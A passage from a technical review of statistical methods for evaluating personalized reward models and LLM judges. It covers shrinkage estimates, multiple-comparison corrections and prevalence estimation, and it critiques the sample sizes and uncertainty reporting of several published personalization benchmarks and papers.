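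Medical researchers make a similar mistake when they sort patients into "responders" and "non-responders". *Interindividual Variability in Functional Food Clinical Trials* cites Atkinson and Batterham, who showed that measured changes can vary considerably even when a treatment has the same effect on everyone. *Expanding the investigation of meaningful effects in physiology research* adds that researchers sometimes then look for traits that distinguish responders, which is wasted effort if the two groups differ only by luck.

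The raw share can also be too low. In the running example, 66% of users truly gain, but only about 45% have a measured gain above zero. Counting the users whose shrunk estimate is above zero gives about 83%, because shrinkage turns small measured losses into small estimated gains. Averaging the users' posterior probabilities of a gain gives 66%, which is correct if the model is correct. Even then, the result depends on the spread of true gains, which is uncertain. With an average gain of 2 points, a spread of 2 points would mean that 84% of users gain, and a spread of 7 would mean that 61% do.

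### Shrinkage inside the reward model

Developers can also build shrinkage into the reward model, where it changes the scores themselves and not only the estimate of each user's gain. *PEBS* (Raj, 2026) does this with the ratings in PRISM, which run from 0 to 100. People use such scales differently. One person's 60 may be another's 80, and some people spread their ratings more widely than others.

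*PEBS* starts from a reward model trained on everyone's preferences, which gives response $i$ a score $r_i$. *PEBS* then predicts user $j$'s rating as $\alpha_j r_i + \beta_j$. The slope $\alpha_j$ reflects how strongly the user's ratings follow the score, and the offset $\beta_j$ reflects how generous the user is. *PEBS* fits a separate regression for each user. It then estimates the variance of the slopes and offsets across users by the subtraction described above, replacing negative variance estimates with zero. Finally, it shrinks each user's slope and offset toward the population values with the weight $w$.

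Raj tested this on 1,394 PRISM users with at least six ratings each.

| Method | Typical error on held-out ratings | Change from population fit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No calibration | 27.13 | 6.3% worse |
| One slope and offset for everyone | 25.52 | baseline |
| Separate fit for each user, no shrinkage | 23.73 | 7.02% better |
| Separate fit with shrinkage (*PEBS*) | 23.33 | 8.58% better |

A user-level bootstrap gives a 95% interval of 7.59% to 9.42% for the last figure, which is solid evidence that rating predictions improve on average. Shrinkage contributes only about 1.6 percentage points of that improvement, because the unshrunk fits already predict well.

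Most of the improvement comes from learning that some people give higher ratings than others, rather than from learning which responses they like. When Raj shrank only the offsets, the error fell by 7.46%, which is 87% of the full improvement. This reduction remained even when Raj permuted the reward scores so that they carried no information about the responses. Only the remaining improvement, about one percentage point, requires a reward model that can distinguish between responses.

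Offsets are also much easier to learn than gains in accuracy. Their spread across PRISM users is about 10.8 points and the noise in a single rating is 23.5 points, so about five ratings give a weight of one half. In the running example, estimating a user's gain with that weight takes 80 comparisons.

*PEBS* left pair accuracy unchanged at 68.34%, because adding a constant to a user's scores and multiplying them by a positive number can't change which of two responses scores higher. One of the 1,394 users had a slightly negative slope, but this made no difference on the test pairs. The disagreement rate $d$ is therefore zero, and so is every per-user gain as defined here.

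The change could still matter in training, where the size of a score difference counts. Raj found that the average log-likelihood loss on held-out pairs fell by 5.7%. The median change was close to zero, so a minority of cases produced the improvement. Raj attributes the improvement to users with unusual offsets, but an offset cancels when one response's score is subtracted from the other's, so differences in slope seem a more likely explanation.

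The improvement depends on how the data are split. It was 7.55% when the method was trained on a user's earlier ratings and tested on later ones, and 5.88% when whole conversations were held out. Ratings from the same conversation probably have something in common, such as the topic or the person's mood, and a random split lets the method use it. The 5.88% figure is therefore the better guide to how the method would do in a new conversation, and offsets alone account for 4.70 points of it.

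Raj also reports that *PEBS* helped 71.9% of users and hurt 28.1%. These are raw shares, so some of the apparent gains and losses may be due to chance in the users' test ratings.

*Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (Lee, Kweon and colleagues, 2026) pools information across users, which can change the predicted winner. Its model represents each user's preferences as a probability distribution that narrows as the user supplies more comparisons. The model uses this distribution to weight a few scoring functions shared by all users, so people with little data can benefit from patterns learned from others.

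Pooling inside the model changes its predictions and so can raise or lower a user's true gain, whereas shrinking the estimated gains during evaluation improves the estimates without changing the true gains. A model that pools well may still have been tested on only 15 comparisons per user, and its uncertainty about a user's preferences is not the same as the uncertainty about how much that user gained. Researchers who pool inside the model still need held-out comparisons, and should report the unshrunk average gain along with any shrunk estimates for individuals.

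### When the assumptions fail

The bell curve for true gains is an assumption, and other populations can have the same average and spread. The table compares three such populations, each with an average gain of 2 points and a spread of 5. The last two columns are for a user whose personalized model won three disagreements and lost none.

| True gains in the population | Share of users who gain | Estimated gain for this user | Probability that this user gains |
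| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bell curve | 66% | 5 points | 85% |
| Half gain 7 points, half lose 3 | 50% | 5 points | 80% |
| 14% gain 14.5 points, the rest gain nothing | 14% | 6.5 points | 45% |

The estimated gain hardly depends on the assumed shape of the population. This agrees with Efron and Morris, who argue that shrinkage estimates depend mainly on means and variances and so don't need a true bell curve. But the probability of a gain and the share of users who benefit both depend heavily on the shape, and the data can barely distinguish these populations. The last population would raise the skewness of the measured gains by about 0.1, but with 400 users skewness has a standard error of 0.12. A claim that "two thirds of users benefit" therefore rests mostly on the assumed shape, and researchers should recompute the share under several shapes before publishing.

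In *PEBS*, the bell-curve assumptions appear to have failed on one dataset, MultiPref. Raj derived a formula that uses a short pilot to predict the improvement. It was accurate to within 0.2 percentage points on four other datasets, although one of these was an easy test because its groups were so large that there was hardly any shrinkage. On MultiPref, where people express preferences on a five-point scale, the formula predicted an improvement of 17.96%, but the actual improvement was 0.47%. Raj attributes the error to the scale, which doesn't produce bell-shaped data, and suggests using other distributions for such data.

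Shrinkage can also be unfair to unusual people. Efron and Morris deliberately included Roberto Clemente, an exceptional hitter, among their 18 players. He had hit .400, shrinkage reduced his estimate to .290, and he went on to hit .346. They suggest capping how far shrinkage can move any one estimate. The cap raised Clemente's estimate to .351 but worsened the estimate for Thurman Munson, who had started badly and recovered.

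In the running example, shrinkage gives a larger typical error than the raw measurement only for users whose true gain is more than about 13 points from the average. That is about 1% of users if the true gains follow a bell curve. A cap on how far shrinkage can move an estimate, like Efron and Morris's, would help these users but allow too little shrinkage for everyone else. With a cap of about 0.7 standard errors, or 8 points, a user with a measured gain of 40 points would get an estimate of 32, even though 20% disagreement makes any gain above 20 points impossible.

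Shrinking users' estimates toward the right average is more useful. The last section described 40 heavy users with an average gain of 6 points and 360 light users with an average loss of 1. If all 400 estimates shrink toward the overall average of −0.3, a heavy user who measures exactly 6 points on 60 comparisons gets an estimate of only 0.4. Letting the expected gain depend on how much adaptation data a user supplied would avoid this. Demographic groups may be less useful. Raj tested whether six characteristics, including age, region and politics, predicted PRISM users' slopes and offsets. Only gender had a clear effect, and it explained less than 2% of the variation in offsets.

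Finally, the estimate of $\tau^2$ can come out at zero or below, which software reports as zero. Every weight is then zero, so every user gets the population average with no uncertainty about individual differences. If the true spread is 5 points, this happens about 1% of the time with 400 users and about 22% of the time with a pilot of 50. If the true spread is 2 points, it happens about a third of the time even with 400 users. A zero therefore means only that the study couldn't detect differences, not that everyone is the same. In *Creating a digital poet* (2026), a model of whether people thought a poem was human-written gave variances of effectively zero for participants and poems, and the paper carefully concludes only that it found no detectable effect of either.

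A Bayesian fit handles this better because it averages over all plausible values of $\tau$ instead of relying on one. *Autoscoring Anticlimax* (2026), an analysis of studies on automated grading, refitted its main model this way to avoid the overconfidence that zero estimates cause. A Bayesian fit also helps when the estimate is above zero but imprecise. Across the 95% interval for $\tau^2$ in the running example, the weight ranges from 0.02 to 0.26, and the estimate for the user whose measured gain was 20 points ranges from 2.4 to 6.7. Any list of users who gained should account for this uncertainty and for false discoveries, because some of the 400 users may appear to have gained only by chance.

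## Testing many users at once

To list the users who gained, a researcher could test all 400 and keep the significant results. If personalization changed no one's accuracy and each test had a false positive rate of exactly 5%, about 20 users would have significant results by chance, half with apparent gains and half with apparent losses. The familywise error rate, the probability of at least one false finding, would be practically 100%. Even eight independent tests at the 5% level have a 34% chance of producing at least one false finding. *Why we (usually) don't have to worry about multiple comparisons* (Gelman, Hill and Yajima, 2009) uses an example of this size, a programme for premature babies at eight sites.

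With 15 comparisons per user, though, missed gains are a much bigger problem than false ones. The exact sign test can't reach significance with fewer than six disagreements, so its real false positive rate in the running example is only 0.16%. The table shows how many of the 400 users we would expect each version of the test to flag.

| Version of the test | If no one gains or loses | In the running example |
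| --- | --- | --- |
| Exact | 0.6 users | 1.6 users |
| Mid-p | 3 users | 6 users |
| Large-sample | 13 users | 20 users |

About 262 users in the running example truly gain, and the exact test detects one or two of them. The large-sample test flags about 20 users, but chance alone would produce 13, and the estimated effect has the wrong sign for about three of the 20. The exact test becomes less conservative only slowly as the data grow. Fagerland and colleagues found that its false positive rate is barely above 3% even with 100 pairs of observations.

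### Bonferroni, Holm and Benjamini–Hochberg

The Bonferroni correction divides the significance threshold by the number of tests, which gives $0.05/400 = 0.000125$. The probability of at least one false finding can't exceed the sum of the individual probabilities, which is $400 \times 0.000125$, or 5%. This limit holds whether or not the tests are independent, although Gelman and colleagues write that the correction implicitly assumes independence.

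To reach this threshold, the models must disagree on at least 14 of a user's 15 comparisons, and the same model must win every disagreement. At a 20% disagreement rate, the chance of at least 14 disagreements is about two in a billion. The correction reduces power less when users supply a lot of data. Detecting a 5-point gain with 80% power would take about 1,750 comparisons per user, instead of 626 without the correction.

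Holm's method gives the same guarantee as Bonferroni and is never stricter. It sorts the p-values and compares the smallest with $0.05/400$, the next with $0.05/399$, and so on, stopping at the first failure. The first step is identical to Bonferroni, so if no user passes Bonferroni, none passes Holm. A user with 13 unanimous disagreements could pass only after 196 other users had passed.

Researchers also have to decide which tests to correct together as a family. *Species-Level Reconfiguration and Retrospective Bridging Assessment of a Multiplex PCR Panel*, which compares two versions of a diagnostic test on 743 specimens, applies the Holm correction separately to the pathogen results and the drug resistance results. For a list of users who gained, the family includes the tests for all users, even those left off the list.

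The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure tolerates some false findings but limits the false discovery rate, which is their expected share of the list. It sorts the $m$ p-values from smallest to largest and finds the largest $i$ for which

$$p_{(i)} \le \frac{i}{m}\,q$$

where $q$ is the tolerated rate, usually 5%. The $i$ users with the smallest p-values go on the list. The reasoning is that if no one gained, about $mp$ of the users would have p-values of $p$ or less. If $i$ users do, then at most about $mp/i$ of them are false findings. The original proof assumed independent tests, and later work extended it to some kinds of dependence. At the eight sites, seven results were significant without correction, six with Benjamini–Hochberg and five with Bonferroni.

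In the running example, a user with six unanimous disagreements has $p = 0.031$ and is included in the list only if at least 250 users have p-values that low.

| Unanimous disagreements | P-value | Users who must do at least this well | Users expected to have this many disagreements or more |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 6 | 0.031 | 250 | 24 |
| 7 | 0.016 | 125 | 7 |
| 8 | 0.0078 | 63 | 2 |
| 10 | 0.0020 | 16 | 0.05 |
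| 14 | 0.00012 | 1 | practically none |

The procedure therefore returns an empty list in almost every study of this size. Even a researcher who accepted a list that was half false would need 25 users with six unanimous disagreements, but only about 24 users have six disagreements at all. The procedure works much better when each test has plenty of data. *The economics of accuracy for medical reasoning with large language models* applies it to 25 McNemar tests on datasets of 655 to 7,663 items, where the p-values are so small that correction hardly matters.

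### Corrections for discrete p-values

Bonferroni and Benjamini–Hochberg both treat every user with no gain as having a 3.1% chance of a p-value of 0.031 or less. But a user with three disagreements can't get a p-value below 0.25, so they can't produce a false finding. Heller and Gur (2011), in *False discovery rate controlling procedures for discrete tests*, warn that Benjamini–Hochberg can be highly conservative on such data. The remedy is to work out which p-values each user could have obtained and count only the false findings that are possible.

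Westfall, Troendle and Pennello (2010), in *Multiple McNemar Tests*, do this for the familywise error rate, using the exact distributions of all the McNemar tests together. In a simple version of the method, the disagreement counts in the running example imply only 0.65 users with p-values of 0.031 or less if no one gained, whereas Bonferroni would allow for 12.5. For p-values of 0.0078 or less, the counts imply 0.012 users, which is well below 0.05, so eight unanimous disagreements are enough instead of 14. However, only about two users have eight disagreements, and about one study in 20 would find anyone.

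*Multiple testing with discrete data* (2014) describes Heyse's similar change to Benjamini–Hochberg. It puts the expected number of false findings at 0.65 instead of 12.5, so results with $p = 0.031$ count as significant if 13 users have results at least that strong, instead of 250. The running example produces one or two such users. With two, the estimated share of false findings is about a third. The evidence that Heyse's version controls the false discovery rate comes from simulations.

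Researchers can get most of this benefit by testing only the users with six or more disagreements. They can count disagreements from the two models' predictions without looking at anyone's choices, so the filter doesn't favour either model. With 24 users left, Benjamini–Hochberg requires 15 of them to have $p = 0.031$ or less.

All these methods assume that, for a user with no gain, each disagreement is an independent coin flip. Pairs from one set of ratings are not independent, as an earlier section showed, so a method that relies on exact distributions will be too lenient.

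### The probability that one finding is false

The false discovery rate describes a whole list, whereas the local false discovery rate is the probability that one particular user has no gain, given that user's result. *False Discovery Rate Control via Bayesian Mirror Statistic* (2025) sets out the usual two-groups model, in which a share $\pi_0$ of cases have no effect and the rest do:

$$\text{fdr}(x) = \frac{\pi_0 f_0(x)}{\pi_0 f_0(x) + (1-\pi_0) f_1(x)}$$

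Here $f_0(x)$ is the probability of result $x$ for a user with no gain, and $f_1(x)$ is its probability for a user with a gain.

One of the populations in the last section fits this model, with 14% of users gaining 14.5 points and the rest gaining nothing. For users who gain, the personalized model wins about 86% of disagreements. It wins six out of six with probability 0.41 for these users and 0.016 for the others, so

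$$\text{fdr} = \frac{0.86 \times 0.016}{0.86 \times 0.016 + 0.14 \times 0.41} \approx 0.19$$

A user with a p-value of 0.031 can therefore still have a 19% chance of having gained nothing. If only 5% of users gained, that chance would be 42%.

*Comment* (2008), a response to the statistician Bradley Efron, argues that the local rate, not the p-value, is the fundamental quantity in large-scale testing. It also stresses the importance of estimating $f_0$ and the share of real effects. Geneticists can estimate these from thousands of genes. In personalization, the coin-flip assumption supplies $f_0$, but 400 users with 15 comparisons each provide little information about $\pi_0$ or $f_1$. Benjamini–Hochberg avoids the problem by making no assumption about $f_1$ and setting $\pi_0$ to 1, the worst case.

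### Whether a hierarchical model makes correction unnecessary

Gelman and colleagues argue that researchers should usually fit a hierarchical model instead of correcting p-values. They doubt that real effects are ever exactly zero, and worry more about sign and magnitude errors. Classical corrections widen each estimate's interval without moving the estimate. For a difference between two users, shrinkage instead multiplies the usual z-score (the difference divided by its standard error) by

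$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1 + (\sigma^2/n)/\tau^2}}$$

In the running example the factor is 0.40, so two users' measured gains would have to differ by about 80 points, instead of 32, before a 95% interval for the difference excluded zero. If users truly differed a lot, the factor would be close to 1 and the model would barely correct anything.

The paper tests this on a simulation based on test coaching in eight schools, where the true effects differ by less than the noise. With classical intervals, 7% of pairs of schools differed significantly, and only 63% of those differences had the right sign. With hierarchical intervals, 0.5% of pairs differed significantly, and 89% of those differences had the right sign. At least one difference was significant in 47% of classical analyses and 5% of hierarchical ones, although the hierarchical model used no extra information. When the true effects varied twice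 as much, 3% of pairs differed significantly under the hierarchical model, and 96% of those differences had the right sign.

Gelman's blog post *Bayesian inference completely solves the multiple comparisons problem* (2016) simulates a million effects whose spread is half the noise in each measurement, close to the ratio of 0.43 in the running example. Classical intervals excluded zero for 73,774 effects, and 14% of those estimates had the wrong sign. Bayesian intervals excluded zero for only 62, and two of those estimates had the wrong sign.

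The argument that effects are never exactly zero is weaker in personalization, because a personalized model can predict the same winners as the generic one for some users, making their gains exactly zero. In *PEBS*, the two models predicted the same winners for every user.

The post also states that its results assume a correct prior and data model. If the assumed population is wrong, the error rate is no longer guaranteed. Suppose a researcher lists every user with a measured gain of 27 points or more, because a bell-curve model gives most of them at least a 90% probability of gaining. The table applies this rule to the three populations from the last section, which have the same average and spread.

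| True gains in the population | Users on the list | Share of the list with no gain or a loss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Bell curve | 17 | 9% |
| Half gain 7 points, half lose 3 | 17 | 12% |
| 14% gain 14.5 points, the rest gain nothing | 19 | 39% |

The list looks much the same in each case, so reporting a 9% error rate for it depends on assuming a normal distribution.

Ogle, Peltier and colleagues (2019), in *Should we be concerned about multiple comparisons in hierarchical Bayesian models?*, tested the argument on simulated ecological data with 5 to 20 groups, some of which had identical true means. The hierarchical model's familywise error rate exceeded 5% in about 73% of 2,016 scenarios, but it was never higher than that of separate estimates. The 73% figure depends on the scenarios chosen. In many of them, the model pooled very little because the samples or the differences between groups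 were large.

Ogle and colleagues measure pooling on a scale from 0, when each group has its own estimate, to 1, when all groups share one. Error rates were acceptable when pooling was above about 0.65, and unequal group sizes made them worse. The running example would score about 0.84, which is the weight on the population average. For a user with 320 comparisons, that weight is only 0.20, so heavy users get much less protection from these errors.

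Strong pooling can make intervals too narrow if users' true values don't follow the assumed bell curve. *Robust Empirical Bayes Confidence Intervals* (Armstrong, Kolesár and Plagborg-Møller, 2020) shows that nominal 95% intervals around shrunk estimates can contain the true value as little as 74% of the time, and that the potential shortfall grows with the amount of shrinkage. The paper's method keeps the shrunk estimate but widens the interval enough to maintain 95% average coverage for any population with the same spread. In the running example, the simplest version of this interval extends about 15 points either side of the estimate, compared with 9 for the ordinary hierarchical interval and 23 for the interval without shrinkage. Because the coverage is averaged over all users, 20 of the 400 intervals can miss the true value, and those misses could fall mostly on the users with the largest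 measured gains, who are the ones on the list.

A hierarchical model is still the better way to estimate individual gains, because the classical corrections select no users and leave the exaggerated estimates unchanged. *A Bayesian Bradley-Terry model to compare multiple ML algorithms* (2022) applies Gelman's argument to comparing algorithms but describes multiple Bayesian comparisons as a still unclear issue. For personalization, it is sensible to report the error rate of any list of selected users under several plausible populations.

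### Questions that 400 users can answer

Researchers can learn more from the same data if they don't try to identify which users gained. The easiest question to answer is whether any user gained. If none did, the personalized model would win at most half of all disagreements on average. In the running example it wins about 660 of 1,200, which has a one-sided p-value of 0.0003, and the test has about 95% power. An earlier section criticized this pooled test for ignoring differences between users, but there are no such differences if no one gains or loses. A significant result shows that at least one user gained, but not that users gain on average.

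Fisher's method, which adds the logarithms of the individual p-values, tests the same hypothesis. Its standard version assumes continuous p-values and therefore has much less power with so few disagreements.

A partial conjunction test asks whether at least $u$ of the $m$ users gained. *Testing partial conjunction hypotheses under dependency, with applications to meta-analysis* (2021) explains the method, which Benjamini and Heller introduced. The test drops the $u-1$ most favourable results and checks whether anyone gained among the remaining users. A significant result means that even if every dropped user truly gained, at least one more did too. *Discussion of "Multiple Testing for Exploratory Research"* (2012) points out that running the test for $u = 1, 2, 3, \ldots$ until the result is no longer significant gives a lower confidence bound on the number of real effects.

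In a typical run of the running example, applying this procedure to total wins and losses shows with 95% confidence that at least about 15 of the 400 users gained. The true number is about 262, so the bound is very cautious, but the procedure needs no assumption about the shape of the population. It does need users' results to be independent, which they aren't if users judged the same prompts. *Replicability Analysis for Natural Language Processing* (2017) uses the same idea to estimate the number of datasets on which one algorithm beats another, with far more data behind each p-value.

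Ince, Paton and colleagues (2021), in *Bayesian inference of population prevalence*, start from the number of individually significant people. One of their simulations has 50 people whose effects average zero but vary widely. With 500 trials each, 32 people are significant, although a test of the average finds nothing. If $k$ of $n$ people are significant and the test's false positive rate is $\alpha$, they estimate the prevalence as

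$$\hat\gamma = \frac{k/n - \alpha}{1 - \alpha}$$

For 24 significant people out of 30, this gives 79%. The estimate is the share of people who would show a true positive result in the same experiment, which can be much smaller than the share with a real effect. In the running example, the large-sample test flags about 20 of 400 users and has a false positive rate of 3.2%, so the estimated prevalence is about 2%, although 66% of users gain. Using the nominal false positive rate of 5% instead would give an estimate of zero. A two-sided test also counts losses, so a claim about gains needs a one-sided test.

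Prevalence estimation assumes the same false positive rate for everyone, which is false here if some users supply more comparisons than others. *Within-participant statistics for cognitive science* also requires each person's test to control its false positive rate. Prevalence estimates therefore work well for studies with hundreds of comparisons per user but poorly for PRISM.

Ince and colleagues also overstate the evidence that a few significant individual results provide. They argue that two significant results out of five people ($p = 0.0012$) are stronger evidence than a p-value of 0.008 for the average of 50 people. But 0.0012 is the probability of three or more significant results out of five. The probability of two or more is 0.023, which makes the result from five people the weaker evidence.

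Developers often most need to know whether a particular group gained. For a group of 100 users, chosen before anyone sees the results, the minimum detectable average gain is 3.5 points. Testing four such groups with a Bonferroni correction raises this to 4.2 points, a small increase compared with correcting for 400 users. The 40 heavy users from the bootstrap section have 60 comparisons each and an average gain of 6 points, which would be significant almost every time. That result would support turning personalization on for heavy users as a group, though some of them may still do worse with it.

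### Choices made after seeing the results

Corrections can only account for the tests that researchers count. Gelman and colleagues return to the survey in which attractive parents seemed to have more daughters. The published result compared parents in the most attractive of five categories with those in the other four, but the researcher could have divided the categories elsewhere or used other waves of the survey. Gelman and colleagues count 20 plausible comparisons, which would lower the Bonferroni threshold to 0.0025, below the published p-value of 0.015.

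Researchers evaluating personalization have at least as many choices. If the average gain is zero and a researcher splits the 400 users by country into ten groups of 40, the chance that at least one country shows a significant gain or loss is 40%. Training runs are a more serious problem. If the measured gain has a standard deviation of 1 point across runs, as in an earlier example, a researcher who reports the best of five runs with a user-level interval will find a significant gain nearly half the time. Even a single run chosen in advance would show a false gain about 15% of the time, because the interval ignores variation between runs.

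Some choices also change what the result means. A minimum of 50 comparisons per user would remove the 360 light users from the bootstrap example and turn an average loss of 0.3 points into a gain of 6. The gain is real for the users who remain, but reporting it as the effect on users in general is misleading. Choosing the weakest of several generic baselines or reporting only the dataset on which personalization worked is similarly misleading.

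A researcher can run into the multiple comparisons problem without trying many analyses. *Gelman recognizes his error-statistical (Bayesian) foundations* (2014) quotes Gelman on the irony of spending so much time worrying about multiple comparisons after writing that we usually needn't. It also cites his later work with Eric Loken on the "garden of forking paths", which covers researchers who chose their hypothesis in advance and didn't search the data for significant results. Someone who runs only one analysis may still have chosen a cut-off after seeing the data, and would have chosen a different one if the data had looked different.

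Selection can easily enter even a careful analysis. The medical study with 25 McNemar tests compared only pairs of models whose accuracies were already far apart, then corrected for 25 tests. The paper calls this rule conservative, but the pairs were selected based on the data, so the correction should cover every pair that could have qualified. This probably makes no difference for p-values as small as those in the study, but it would for p-values near 0.03.

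With pure noise from 400 users, a test with an actual 5% false positive rate will find at least two users significant in practically every analysis. Ince and colleagues suggest that testing individuals offers some protection, because it would take about 400 analyses of pure noise to make two participants significant by chance, but that figure applies only to two people specified in advance.

Showing only the most improved users is the most extreme form of selection. Even if personalization helped no one, the ten best of the 400 users would have an average measured gain of about 27 points. In the running example, the ten best would have an average measured gain of about 31 points and an average true gain of about 7. A chart of these users, or quotations from them, will make almost any personalized model look impressive.

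Pre-specification removes most of these choices. Before scoring either model on the held-out comparisons, researchers write down the baseline, the datasets, the minimum number of comparisons, the weighting of users, the groups and the test, and commit to averaging over all training runs. They can still explore the data afterwards, as long as they label the results as exploratory. Gelman (2017) recommends analyzing all the statistical comparisons together in a hierarchical model instead of selecting a few and adjusting their p-values. For ten countries, this would mean reporting all ten shrunk estimates.

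Researchers can use fresh comparisons to check whether the users they selected really improved. If users can't supply more, researchers can split the existing ones. Suppose they use 8 of each user's 15 comparisons to choose the 100 most improved users, and the other 7 to test them. The chosen users would show an average gain of about 23 points on the first set and about 4 points on the second. The second figure is an unbiased estimate of the group's true average gain, and it would be significant about 60% of the time. Comparisons from the same conversation have to stay in the same set. Researchers should also split only once, because repeating the split until the result is significant would reintroduce selection bias.

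## How well published personalization claims are supported

No one seems to have systematically counted how many personalization papers lack the power to support their claims. The closest equivalent is a 2020 paper by Card and colleagues on language research in general. They found that several test sets in GLUE, a group of language-understanding tests, were too small to confirm most attempted improvements on the best existing model. They also calculated that the most common design for human rating studies has too little power to detect the small differences researchers usually look for. Power was better in machine translation, where a typical test set of 2,000 sentences had about a 75% chance of detecting a one-point improvement in BLEU, a score for overlap with a reference translation. The later findings by Lee and Messing, mentioned in earlier sections, aren't specific to personalization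 either.

A reader can still check an individual paper by looking at how many users and held-out pairs it had, how large its gain over a generic model was, and what its reported uncertainty covers. The tables below give these details for four papers. These papers are a selected sample, so they can't show how common any problem is.

Ryan and colleagues tested their personas by adding them to the prompts of general-purpose language models acting as judges, and by training reward models on prompts that contained them. In *P-GenRM*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to infer a persona and scoring criteria from three of a user's past choices and then score both responses. The other two papers are *PerSPL*, whose method learns partly from unlabelled responses, and *Personalized RewardBench*, which compares many reward models with and without information about the user.

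The first table gives the gains in percentage points. The minimum detectable gains assume independent comparisons and a spread of 5 points, as in the running example.

| Personalized model and data | Users × held-out pairs | Gain over generic model | Detectable at 10% disagreement | At 20% | At 30% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ryan and colleagues, judge, Arena | 89 × 3 | 5.3 | 5.5 | 7.6 | 9.2 |
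| Ryan and colleagues, judge, PRISM | 378 × 8 | 3.4 | 1.8 | 2.4 | 2.9 |
| Ryan and colleagues, reward model, Arena | 89 × 3 | 0.7 | 5.5 | 7.6 | 9.2 |
| Ryan and colleagues, reward model, PRISM | 378 × 8 | 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.4 | 2.9 |
| Zhang and colleagues, Arena | 89 × 3 | 5.5 | 5.5 | 7.6 | 9.2 |
| Zhang and colleagues, PRISM | 378 × 8 | 2.1 | 1.8 | 2.4 | 2.9 |
| *PerSPL*, Arena | 38 × 15 | 2.8 | 4.3 | 5.7 | 6.8 |
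| *Personalized RewardBench*, one method | 2,830 × 1 | 0.9 | 1.7 | 2.4 | 2.9 |

The rows for Ryan and colleagues use their largest model, which has 70 billion parameters, and the rows for Zhang and colleagues use an 8-billion-parameter model. Zhang and colleagues say their evaluation data come from 131 and 720 users, which are the totals for all of PersonalRewardBench, so their rows are based on the assumption that they used the benchmark's standard test users.

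Only the judge's gain on PRISM is above the minimum detectable gain at all three disagreement rates. The other gains may be real, but most of these tests had less than an 80% chance of detecting a gain of the reported size.

| Paper | What "±" measures | Paired test of the gain | Users resampled |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ryan and colleagues, main results | 95% bootstrap interval for one model's accuracy | No | Apparently not |
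| Ryan and colleagues, other judges | 95% interval over five runs | Permutation test, apparently on runs | No |
| Zhang and colleagues | Standard error over five runs | No | No |
| *PerSPL* | Standard deviation over five seeds | Paired by seed only | No |
| *Personalized RewardBench* | 95% Wilson interval for one model's accuracy | No | Unnecessary with one pair per user |

None of the four papers reports an uncertainty interval for its gain that accounts for which users were sampled. Raj's *PEBS* did resample users, but it improved rating predictions and left pairwise accuracy unchanged.

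### Counting the pairs behind a percentage

The accuracies that Ryan and colleagues report for their fine-tuned reward models imply that the Arena test set has 284 pairs. Each accuracy matches a whole number of pairs out of 284. For example, 69.01% is 196 pairs and 71.48% is 203. The benchmark has 89 Arena test users, so each supplied an average of about three pairs.

The judges' accuracies fit a total of 568, exactly twice as many. The most likely explanation is that each judge saw every pair in both orders, to offset language models' frequent tendency to favour a response for its position. Ryan and colleagues used both orders when they filtered the benchmark, but their description of the test doesn't make clear whether they did so there too. The widths of the PRISM intervals imply the same doubling, with about 3,000 pairs for most reward models and about 6,000 for the judges.

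If each pair counts twice, the judges' intervals are too narrow, because two answers about one pair still reflect only one choice by the user. On Arena, the intervals extend about 4.1 points either side, as they would with 568 independent judgements. If a judge always gave the same answer in both orders, the correct figure would be 5.8 points.

The bootstrap probably resampled pairs rather than users, since the interval widths closely match the formula for independent pairs. This makes little difference on Arena, where users have about three pairs each. On PRISM, if accuracy varies between users with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, the intervals should be about 15% wider, and wider still if pairs from the same set of ratings are dependent.

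On Arena, the best personalized judge got 30 more judgements right than the default judge, or about 15 pairs if each pair counts twice. This difference would be significant under the large-sample McNemar test only if the two judges disagreed on fewer than about 21% of pairs, and prompts this different could easily produce more disagreement. The PRISM gain of 3.4 points, or about 104 pairs, is much stronger evidence because it would be significant at almost any disagreement rate. If shared ratings doubled the variance, it would still be significant at disagreement rates up to about 46%.

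The fine-tuned reward models provide a stricter test, because their generic version has already learned what Arena and PRISM users tend to like. With the largest model, adding personas raised Arena accuracy from 71.48% to 72.18%, or two more pairs out of 284. The lowest possible exact p-value for a net gain of two pairs is 0.5, which occurs when the models disagree on only those two pairs. The largest gain on Arena was four pairs, with an 8-billion-parameter model, and the lowest possible p-value for that gain is 0.125.

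Ryan and colleagues write that these improvements "fall within confidence intervals" and recommend their method mainly for prompted judges. That is a fair reading of their results. They are less cautious in the abstract, where they say that combining their prompts with a reward model achieves top performance on the benchmark. On Arena, this claim depends on the two pairs. On PRISM, a generic reward model has the highest accuracy in their main results, 64.29%.

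The evaluation included 12 comparisons between a personalized reward model and the generic version, covering two personalized versions (personas alone, and personas with examples of the user's past choices), three model sizes and two datasets. Personalization raised accuracy in four, lowered it in seven and made no difference in one. The average change was −0.3 points.

A gain on this benchmark also applies only to the kind of pairs it contains. Of the 10,092 Arena pairs from users with enough data, the filters kept 1,338, or 13%. If personalization makes no difference on the removed pairs, a gain of 5.3 points on the benchmark is a gain of about 0.7 points over all of those users' pairs. The same calculation for PRISM reduces 3.4 points to 1.1. *PerSPL* uses Chatbot Arena without these filters, where an off-the-shelf reward model already scores close to 80%. Accuracy figures that two papers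 report "on Chatbot Arena" may therefore not be comparable.

### What the reported uncertainty covers

Ryan and colleagues also tested seven more judges from the Qwen, GPT and Gemini families. They ran the three Qwen models five times each and report 95% intervals over the runs of ±1 to 2.4 points on Arena and about ±0.4 points on PRISM. The bootstrap intervals for their main results are ±4 to 5.8 points on Arena and ±1.2 to 1.8 points on PRISM. The five-run intervals are narrower because every run used the same users and pairs.

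With one of the Qwen models, personalization raised Arena accuracy by 3.2 points ($p < 0.01$). The test appears to compare five runs with personalization to five without. If so, it shows that personalization helps this judge on these 284 pairs. If personalization changes the judge's answer on 10% of pairs, the choice of users and pairs gives the gain a standard error of about 2 points, so the evidence that the gain would hold for new users is much weaker than the p-value suggests.

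On Arena, both Gemini 2.5 models did worse with personalization, but the larger loss is only about five pairs, which chance alone could explain. It is also possible, as Ryan and colleagues suggest, that Google trained the models on the public Arena data, which would make the default prompt unusually strong.

Zhang and colleagues report the standard error over five runs, which is smaller than the standard deviation that other papers report and about half as wide as a 95% interval. For the judge Qwen3-8B on Arena without personalization, Ryan and colleagues report 61.41% ± 0.98, a 95% interval, and Zhang and colleagues report 61.82% ± 1.47, a standard error. The second result therefore implies roughly three to four times as much variation between runs as the first, although its "±" figure is only about 1.5 times as large.

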